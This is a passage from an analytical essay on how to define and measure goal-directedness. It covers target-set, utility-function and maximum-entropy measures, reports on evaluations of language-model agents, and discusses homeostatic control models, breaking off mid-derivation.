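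Other defenders of the feedback account place the target inside the system. Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a system gets its feedback from a representation of the goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. On this view, a knight can search for the Grail by comparing each cup he finds with his idea of the right one. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. But the proposal is plausible for people and many animals, and it is the best available solution to the problem of missing goals.

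An expected-utility model includes beliefs, which the distance model leaves out. Suppose a knight thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the Grail exists and he will find it. If he values finding it at 100 and the search itself at −5, he expects to gain 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 by setting out. His search makes sense given what he wants and believes, even though his distance from the Grail is undefined throughout.

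### Goals without an end state

A driver who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because at any speed she would rather go faster. If an observer sets her target at 100 kilometres an hour or more, she counts as fully successful at 100, even if she could reach 120 but does not try. If the observer raises the target to 150, then 20 and 120 both count as failure. No target reflects that she prefers 120 to 100 and 100 to 20.

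Some animals have goals of this sort. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes how a dung beetle protects its ball of dung from the other beetles at the pile by rolling it away in a straight line, trying to get as far as possible as quickly as it can. It uses the Milky Way to keep its direction over rough ground.

An observer can still measure the beetle's persistence by counting a move as good when it increases the distance from the pile. If 90 of 100 moves do so, and chance would produce 50, the beetle's persistence is 0.8. Plasticity is harder to measure because there is no starting distance to the goal. Researchers who study animal movement often use a different measure, the net distance travelled divided by the length of the path. A beetle that ends up 8 metres away after rolling its ball for 10 metres scores 0.8. This ratio measures how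 straight the path is, but not whether the beetle went "as far as possible", since a beetle that rolls its ball straight for 10 centimetres and stops would score 1.

A goal of keeping things as they are causes a different problem. For example, a machine might have the sole goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and stop acting once a piece has moved. The definition of an optimizing system requires a basin of attraction larger than the target set, but this machine's basin contains nothing outside the target set because the machine never puts a moved piece back. Including the rest of the room in the state space does not help, because the board is already in position in every state from which the machine can succeed.

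Dropping the requirement for a larger basin would make a stone lying undisturbed on the ground qualify too. And if the machine works well, for example by catching a falling lamp before it hits the board, an observer who watches only the board will never see a recovery from a disturbance. Lee and McShea's measures do not solve this problem, because in their model an agent stops moving when it reaches its goal, and the trial ends.

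A better fix is to rank whole histories by how long the position lasts, so that an hour is better than a minute. Putting the pieces back after they have fallen then does not improve a history's rank, as the goal requires. A ranking of board positions could not capture this, since the board looks the same before the fall and after the pieces are put back.

### The choice of distance and state space

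Even with one ordinary target, the verdict depends on how an observer measures distance. Suppose a mouse is on a grid with cheese two squares to its right. A wall covers the square between them and the squares directly above and below that one. The shortest way round is two squares up, two right and two down.

The mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese rises from 2 to 2.24 and then 2.83 before it starts to fall. At the start, each of the three open moves takes the mouse further away, so the chance of a good move, R, is 0, and every mouse scores 0 for persistence there, including the best possible one. One square up, the only move that counts as good is turning back, and R = ⅓. A mouse that correctly keeps going up therefore has a persistence of (0 − ⅓) / (1 − ⅓) = −0.5.

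We can fix this by defining distance as the number of moves left on the shortest open route. The mouse's distance then falls by one at each step, from 6 to 0, and its persistence is 1. But an observer who uses this distance has to solve the maze before scoring the mouse. The distance also depends on what the agent can do. For a bird that could fly over the wall, straight-line distance would have been a reasonable choice.

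The attractor model avoids the problem of detours because it depends only on whether the system ends up in the target set. But it is still sensitive to the choice of state space. For example, a program that sets a variable with 10 possible values to 0 takes 10 starting states to one final state. If the state also includes 20 switches that the program turns off at every step, there are 10 × 2²⁰ starting states, or about 10.5 million, and still only one final state. Measured by the size of its basin, the program now looks about a million times more impressive, even though turning off 20 switches is easy.

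Requiring the simplest state space that describes the system may not settle which one to use, because observers may disagree about which is simplest. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every string. A similar guarantee for goal-directedness would help, but it is unclear whether one is possible.

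An observer also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives the example of a football that could start anywhere in a stadium and ends up in the goal. Many initial states lead to a few final ones, so the entropy of the ball's position falls. The players move the ball using energy from their metabolism, which releases heat and raises entropy elsewhere. So the same events can count as goal-directed or not, depending on what the observer defines as the agent.

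The definition of an optimizing system applies to a closed system that contains everything involved. Under the standard laws of physics, two different microscopic states of a closed system never evolve into the same state, so if the state space includes every molecule, the builders and their bricks do not converge on anything. They converge only under a coarser description, in which the target includes every microscopic arrangement that amounts to a finished house. *Defining optimization* adds that in many physical systems the trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space, so optimization in them can only be temporary.

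None of this makes goal-directedness arbitrary, but a score means little unless the observer also reports the state space, distance and boundary used to compute it. Scores based on different choices of these are not comparable.

### Two targets and a changing target

Suppose an agent on a line has to alternate between visiting 0 and 10. It walks ten steps to 10 and ten steps back, without wasting a move. But half of the moves in each round trip bring it closer to a given target and half take it farther away, so its persistence towards each target is 0, like that of the mouse at its two spouts.

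Combining the two distances does not help. If x is the agent's position, then between the targets:

- The sum of the distances is x + (10 − x) = 10 everywhere, so no move is better than any other.
- The sum of the squared distances, x² + (10 − x)², is 100 at each target and 50 at x = 5. The best agent by this measure stands halfway and never reaches either office.
- The distance to the nearer target is 0 at both ends. An agent that stays at 0 forever is perfect, and the courier gets worse for five steps and better for five, so its persistence is 0 again.

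The third measure would suit a ball in a landscape with two valleys, an example in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023). The ball rolls into one valley or the other, depending on its starting position and speed, and stays there. Reaching either target is enough for the ball, but the courier must reach both and therefore has to leave each target after reaching it. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) explicitly rules this out by requiring an individual that enters its goal state to remain there forever.

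People can also have competing wants. McShea and Babcock give the example of someone who would rather do other things than clear the pine cones from his yard, but does it anyway as the net result of those wants. Adding up wants works well enough when one side is stronger, but if the pulls towards 0 and 10 are equal, they cancel and the courier stands still.

The target model can fit the courier if the state records where the agent is going next as well as where it is. Its route then consists of 20 states, ten on the way out and ten on the way back, and this cycle is an attractor. If someone moves the courier from 4 to 7 on its way to 10, it carries on to 10. This improves the model, but a clock's pendulum now counts as goal-directed too, because it returns to its regular swing after a small knock. The model also does not fit the hungry and thirsty mice, which switched between spouts at irregular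 intervals.

Scoring each leg of the journey separately gives the courier a persistence of 1. This score is meaningful only if the observer fixes the rule for switching targets beforehand. Under the rule "change target on arrival", a random walker still scores about 0. If the observer can choose the current target after seeing each move, every step to the right counts as a step towards 10 and every step to the left as a step towards 0, so the random walker also scores 1.

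Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a principled source for such a rule. They treat goals as transient attractors, linked as means and ends to the organism's maintenance of its own organisation. For example, water could attract a mouse only until its thirst is low. The idea fits animals better than it fits couriers, whose reasons for visiting two offices need not involve keeping themselves alive.

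A goal that changes partway through causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent starts at 0 and moves towards a goal at 100 for 60 steps. Its goal then changes to −100, and it moves that way for 40 steps. Its persistence is 0.2 towards the first goal and −0.2 towards the second, although it always moved towards its current goal. An agent that always wanted to reach 100, but moved the right way only 60 per cent of the time, would also score 0.2. Lee and McShea concede that their result "will not be meaningful" if some property of the agent changes during the journey.

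Splitting the record at the moment of change solves the problem if the observer knows when the goal changed. An observer who has to infer this from the movements risks the same mistake as with the random walker, because any path counts as direct if the goal is assumed to change often enough. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* uses a function that determines an individual's goal from its history and that of its environment. The goal can therefore change lawfully along the way, but not after arrival, because the function must keep assigning the individual any goal it has attained.

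### From a target to a ranking

A target set divides states into two ranks, good enough (inside the set) and not good enough (outside it). The repairs for detours, endless goals and multiple goals all add ranks. The mouse at the wall needs a ranking of squares by the number of moves left, and the driver needs a ranking of speeds. The courier and the machine that guards the chess set need rankings of histories. The courier's histories could be ranked by the number of completed trips between 0 and 10. In 100 steps from 0, the courier completes 10 trips. Only about 32 per cent of random walkers complete at least one, and an agent that settles at 5 completes none.

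A model that ranks every outcome doesn't need to separate target states from the rest. An observer can still test robustness by disturbing the system and seeing how high in the ranking it ends up. The ranking can also include outcomes that never occur, such as finding the Grail, as long as the model separately describes what the agent believes.

A ranking does not solve the equilibrium problem and, if anything, makes it worse. We can describe the marble as ranking low positions above high ones, just as we can find a utility function that fits even a stone.

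## Goals as utility functions

A target set is a crude utility function that assigns 1 to every state in the set and 0 to every other state. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its chance of reaching the target. A utility function with more values can also represent which risks the agent would take. Suppose the driver who likes speed can take a road on which she will certainly average 100 kilometres an hour, or one with a 90 per cent chance of 120 and a 10 per cent chance of 20. If her target is 100 or more, the safe road scores 1 and the risky road 0.9. But if her utilities are 0 for 20, 0.8 for 100 and 1 for 120, the risky road is better, with an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.8. A more cautious driver, with a utility of 0.95 for 100 and the same utilities for the other speeds, should take the safe road. Both drivers rank the three speeds in the same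 order, but they choose differently because the gaps between their utilities differ.

The price of this flexibility is that some utility function fits any behaviour at all.

### A function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used this fact in 2018 against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, which draws on results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that violates the axioms can end up worse off by its own preferences, so a very capable agent should look like a maximiser of expected utility, and therefore like something that pursues a goal. Shah rejected the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing a goal. The reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reduces his case to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

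A simple recipe proves the first premise. Take any policy that always picks a definite action, and let h stand for everything that has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. Under this construction, the creature receives 1 for every twitch.

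The recipe needs a correction if the agent's actions affect how long it survives. Suppose an agent following the policy walks off a cliff on its third move, having collected 3 points. An agent that sidesteps the cliff loses one point but may then keep collecting points for years and outscore it. To prevent this, the function can award no points after the first departure from the policy.

Even preferences that seem circular fit some utility function over whole histories. Someone might pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. Such a function can account for her choices because she may like having made those trades.

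Shah's argument is sound, but it leaves open whether advanced AI will have goals. The theorems describe how an agent should choose if it already cares about outcomes. Showing that a particular system cares about outcomes requires other evidence, such as how its developers trained it. Training that rewards results would tend to remove a preference for walking in circles.

### Fewer functions, or simpler ones

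One response is to allow only utility functions over states, so that utility can't depend on the agent's actions or history. Consider a robot that walks from room A to B to C and back to A forever, although it could stay put or go to either of the other rooms at any time. Let V(A) be the total discounted utility it collects from A onwards, and define V(B) and V(C) likewise. Leaving A for B is optimal only if V(B) is at least as large as V(A) and V(C). By the same reasoning, V(C) and V(A) must each be at least as large as the other two. All three values are therefore equal, which requires the rooms to have equal utility. A utility function over rooms thus fits the robot's behaviour only if it makes the robot indifferent between them, and such a function fits every other behaviour equally well.

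Allowing utility functions over histories admits too many functions, but allowing only functions over states leaves too few. This restriction excludes the robot, but it also excludes the courier who walks between two offices for a good reason. It still doesn't exclude the stone, which has no alternatives and so maximises every function over its positions.

Another response is to prefer simple functions. The recipe's function contains a complete description of the policy, so it is no shorter than a list of everything the agent would do. "Likes cheese" is much shorter, and it also applies to mazes the mouse has never seen. Shah expected a system that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. The *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that his argument is technically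 sound but says it is better to ask whether maximising a utility function is the best explanation of what the system does.

That is close to Dennett's view. He distinguished three ways to predict a system's behaviour. To predict a chess computer's move, one could use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), work out what its program is designed to do (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win and look for a good move (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified when it makes prediction more accurate or easier. A stone also maximises a utility function, but knowing this does not help us predict its behaviour more accurately or easily than physics does.

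In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a way to calculate whether a path through a small grid was more likely to come from a device, which follows mechanical rules, or an agent, which pursues goals. They gave simpler explanations of both kinds higher initial probabilities, then updated these based on the path. The resulting probability of an agent was high when the path went straight to a particular zone and low when it ran in circles.

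A simplified case shows how evidence for a goal accumulates. One hypothesis is that a mouse goes towards cheese 90 per cent of the time, and another is that it turns right 90 per cent of the time. When the cheese is on the right, both hypotheses predict the same moves. If the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left, the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis grow by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three such trials multiply the odds by 729.

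adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, suggests comparing the policy with those that reinforcement learning could produce if it trained an agent on the goal, with more or less computing power. A system close to one of these policies counts as focused on the goal, even if it is bad at achieving it. But policies can be close together when their goals are not. In a comment on the essay, Michele Campolo describes a row of states in which an agent can only step forward or return to the start. With 1,000 states, an agent rewarded at state 500 should turn back there, and one rewarded at state 501 should take one more step. Their policies differ in one state out of 1,000, yet the agent that turns back at 500 never reaches 501, so it fails completely at the other's goal.

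### Goals and planning errors

To predict behaviour from a goal, an observer also needs to know how the agent pursues that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this the agent's planner. A planner p is any rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π = p(R), and it includes all the agent's biases and blind spots. The observer sees the policy and wants to infer the reward function.

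Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, so further observation can't help. Every reward function R remains possible, because there is always a planner that turns R into π. One such planner ignores R and always returns π. The usual ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers, and if two reward functions lead to the same actions in one maze, the observer can try another maze.

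Simplicity seems like a natural remedy here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and the reward together. Suppose a mouse always goes towards cheese. These explanations are among the simplest:

- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The mouse wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is essentially Shah's recipe.
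- The mouse wants to avoid exactly those actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations requires a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. Any other correct explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. This holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

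The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this without proving it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human planning has to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so knowing the policy does not settle what the account should contain.

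Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't determine even the sign of its reward. For any explanation, there is another of nearly the same length that reverses both what the agent wants and how it plans. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing well. An assistant that acts on the reward it infers could do serious harm if it gets the sign wrong. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

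Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. In the discussion of adamShimi's essay, a researcher called Xuan describes a method that assumes agents search for plans with limited effort and replan as they go. It can infer goals from failed attempts, and it distinguishes an agent that searches badly from one that searches well but not for long. Such methods can work well, but this depends on their assumptions about how agents plan being roughly true, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

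### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MEG assumes that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and lets the data determine how much more often. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse at the centre of a grid, with cheese either to the left or to the right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the variables and which of them affect which. The side the cheese is on, S, is left or right with equal probability. S and the mouse's move, D, determine whether it gets the cheese, T.
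2. Choose a decision and a utility function over the target variable. Here the decision is D, and the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. For every expected utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the action chosen. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
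4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does, and subtract the score for guessing at random.

In symbols, for one decision with n possible actions,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. The policies from the third step have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. When β is negative, the agent tends to choose worse actions. For several decisions, MEG adds up their scores and uses a long-run value instead of the immediate expected utility.

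Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policy that matches this expected utility satisfies e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). The average log probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

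Fitting β matters because an overconfident prediction can score worse than a guess. A policy that assigned a 99 per cent probability to the mouse going towards the cheese would have a log score of −0.93. Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would change the log score for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's preferences would be the same.

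Multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because "avoids cheese" predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that any policy that does worse than random could be given a negative score. This separates seekers from avoiders, but only by assuming that neither chooses actions that minimise its own utility. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity cannot justify this assumption.

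MEG is never below 0, and it is exactly 0 if the agent's decisions can't affect the utility. Its maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, so ten choices between two actions allow a score of up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is pursuing the goal and not acting at random, and a longer task offers more chances to collect that evidence.

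If a decision affects a later variable only through an earlier one, the agent's goal-directedness score is provably at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later one. For example, if the agent can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until next week to find evidence of a goal, but can't tell from the score whether the agent wants something for itself or as a means to something else.

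### Measuring MEG on a cliff

If the observer does not know the utility function, MEG can be taken as the highest score over every function in some class. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Each move has a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent up an extra square. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

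In one experiment, the agent followed a good policy but chose a random move some fraction of the time. The version with an unknown utility function used a neural network to search for the function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

| Random moves | MEG for the known reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

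An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the known reward in the other experiment, so making one move in ten at random seems to remove most of the score. A likely reason is that MEG allows for incompetence by modelling agents that make minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, whereas these agents were as likely to step towards the cliff by accident as away from it.

The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. For optimal policies, MEG for the known reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. It generally fell because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. The best function found by the network scored between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

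When the goal was a single square, the network's function scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. A perfect search over a class that included the true reward would have scored at least 37.8. The search guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the search failed to find the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. This may be impractical for large problems. The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move may take an agent to different parts of a maze and get very different scores.

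The choice of target variables matters most. If they include the agent's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score by Shah's recipe. MEG avoids this only if the observer excludes the actions from the targets. But if the observer leaves out what the agent really cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

### A mouse with two goals

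Suppose a mouse always goes towards cheese on even days and away from it on odd days, and an observer sees equal numbers of even and odd days. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, every utility function gives the same prediction for every day, so the best policy goes towards the cheese with a fixed probability q. Its score is ½ log q + ½ log(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½, where it equals −0.69. MEG is 0, the same as for a mouse that moves at random.

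Now add the day to the target variables. A utility function can give +1 for cheese on even days and for no cheese on odd days, and −1 otherwise. The mouse is a perfect maximiser of this function, so its MEG is 0.69. The definition permits this because target variables can include things that the agent does not affect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that takes instructions needs the same treatment. Its goal-directedness becomes fully visible only when the instruction is among the targets. (One could also say that the mouse's goal changes every midnight, and the scores do not favour either description.)

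If three quarters of the observed days are even, the two-goal mouse scores 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25 − log ½ = 0.13 for cheese alone. A clumsy mouse that always wants cheese but goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, regardless of the day, gets the same score. Adding the day distinguishes the two mice, because it raises the two-goal mouse's score to 0.69 and leaves the clumsy mouse's at 0.13. The measures of persistence and plasticity could not make this comparison, because they depended only on the distance to one target.

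Adding target variables can make random behaviour look goal-directed, though. An extra variable never lowers MEG, because the utility function can ignore it. If an observer watches a mouse move at random once a day for ten days and includes the date as a target, some utility function will predict all ten moves perfectly. The observer should therefore choose the variables in advance, or check whether the same function predicts the moves on new days. The even-and-odd rule would pass this test, but a function with a separate entry for each past date would make no prediction for new dates.

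### Testing language models

A language model's actions are the words it produces, so an observer would learn very little from measuring its MEG towards its own text. Researchers have instead given models tasks with outcomes separate from the text, such as building a tower or reaching a square.

The goal-directedness ratio in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* requires an estimate of each model's abilities, so the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations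 of a builder that made the same estimation errors as the model did in this test but always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Repeated measurement makes ordering errors much less common. If two blocks are 9 and 10 centimetres high, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this to about 0.1 per cent.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and running each setting 30 times. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tower task, or on a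 combined task that required measuring blocks and arranging them into two towers of similar height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

Models that performed better were not always more goal-directed. In another task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to plan and build two towers of equal height, while the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had in the separate tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

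The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, and it roughly matched how willing most of them were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. These results are good evidence that the score captures something besides skill at one task, but weaker evidence about motivation. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal well. The experiment measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a lack of effort from a conflict of goals.

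*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internals. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with ten attempts at each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was following the goal rather than a habit of moving in certain directions.

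When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have competed with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

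The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. An average of 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves wrong on the real map, about 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. They infer that many errors came from an imprecise internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

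That is plausible, but chance could explain part of the figure. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong in the actual grid has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map. The figure was indeed highest (88 per cent) in fairly open grids and lowest (37 per cent) in mazes, where usually only one move is right.

Another set of probes predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time from its activity before it reasoned about the task, and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, they predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about its plans. To test whether the model used such information, the researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from grids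 in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they altered all layers at once, either at the map itself or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The evidence therefore suggests that the model has a goal in the representational sense, but does not establish a reliable causal link between its representations and its choices.

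### What depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard base their doubts about objective measurement partly on examples against MEG. They argue that in a maze with no cheese, every mouse would count as pursuing cheese. They acknowledge in a note that MEG gives every mouse 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. This reply is weak because, if MEG measures evidence, a maximum of 0 means that no behaviour in that maze can provide evidence of pursuing cheese.

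"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse near a black hole, which ends up inside whichever way it moves. If the utility function depends only on the final state, the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0. If the function also covers the squares along the way, the same mouse may get a positive score. Nothing about the mouse determines which variables an observer should use.

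They also describe two mice that race for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best move for each depends on how the other reasons. An observer can still use MEG to score one mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score may then be a poor guide to what happens once the other mouse adapts.

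Much of the objection therefore holds for MEG. The mouse has no MEG score until someone specifies the target variables, the possible utility functions and the environment. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. The general rules for MEG establish only that some scores are at least as high as others. For example, adding a target variable never lowers the score. But observers who disagree about what to include can test their choices against new behaviour. If one includes the day and another does not, they will make different predictions about where the mouse goes tomorrow.

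## Keeping several variables near their set points

The courier's targets of 0 and 10 compete because both are values of the same variable. But a mouse can satisfy its needs for both food and water, because drinking doesn't undo a meal. The distance model can handle such goals by giving each its own dimension.

### Essential variables and control hierarchies

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described organisms in terms of essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an organism must keep within certain bounds to survive. The states in which every essential variable is within its bounds form a single target set, which is a rectangle for two variables and a box for three. Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its own connections at random whenever a variable went out of bounds and stopped changing them once all the variables were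 back.

William T. Powers, an American control theorist, arranged control loops in a hierarchy. Each loop compares a perception p with a reference value r and acts to reduce the error, r − p. Higher loops act by setting the reference values of the loops below them. Powers used this to explain why the reflexes that hold a limb in place don't prevent voluntary movement. To move an arm, the brain changes the position at which the reflexes hold it.

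Suppose one loop keeps a room at 20 degrees by setting a target temperature for the water in the radiators, and a second loop runs the boiler to reach that target. The water's target is 40 degrees, plus 5 for each degree the room is below 20. When the room is at 17 degrees the target is 55, and at 19 it is 45. Someone who watches only the boiler sees a goal that keeps changing, although the goal for the room stays at 20 degrees.

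Powers proposed finding out which variable a system controls by gently disturbing a candidate and checking whether the system cancels the effect. If someone opens a window, the room cools less than it would without heating, and the water gets hotter. Richard Marken compared a computer model of such a hierarchy with six volunteers, who used two paddles to keep three lines on a screen 2 centimetres apart while random disturbances moved them. The model's behaviour correlated with theirs at nearly 0.99. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because anyone who does the task well has to cancel the same disturbances with nearly the same movements.

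A hierarchy doesn't help the courier if two higher loops send different reference values to the same lower loop. Ashby's bounds also don't determine which variable an organism should correct first when several are out of range.

### Drive as distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answer that question with a single number. They represent the animal's internal state as a point H = (h₁, …, h_N), with one coordinate for each regulated variable, and its set points as another point, H*. The drive is the distance between them:

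D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The parameters m and n determine how deficits combine. With m = n = 2, the drive is ordinary Euclidean distance, and with m = n = 1 it is the plain sum of the deficits. If an action changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 2, and drive is Euclidean distance. Its drive is √(36 + 4) = 6.32. One unit of food reduces this to √(25 + 4) = 5.39, and one unit of water reduces it to √(36 + 1) = 6.08, so the animal eats. As it continues, the two rewards converge:

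| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The animal eats four units of food, is then indifferent between eating and drinking, and starts drinking after a fifth unit, although its set points and drive function stay the same.

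The first unit of water is worth 0.24 to this animal and would be worth 1 if it were not hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Euclidean distance matches animal behaviour less well when there is only one deficit. Each unit of food is then worth 1 until the deficit is gone, but animals work harder for food the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single deficit of 6 produces a drive of 36, and the first unit of food is worth 36 − 25 = 11. At a deficit of 2, a unit is worth only 3.

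Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. In discrete time, the proof takes one line. Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the total reward is

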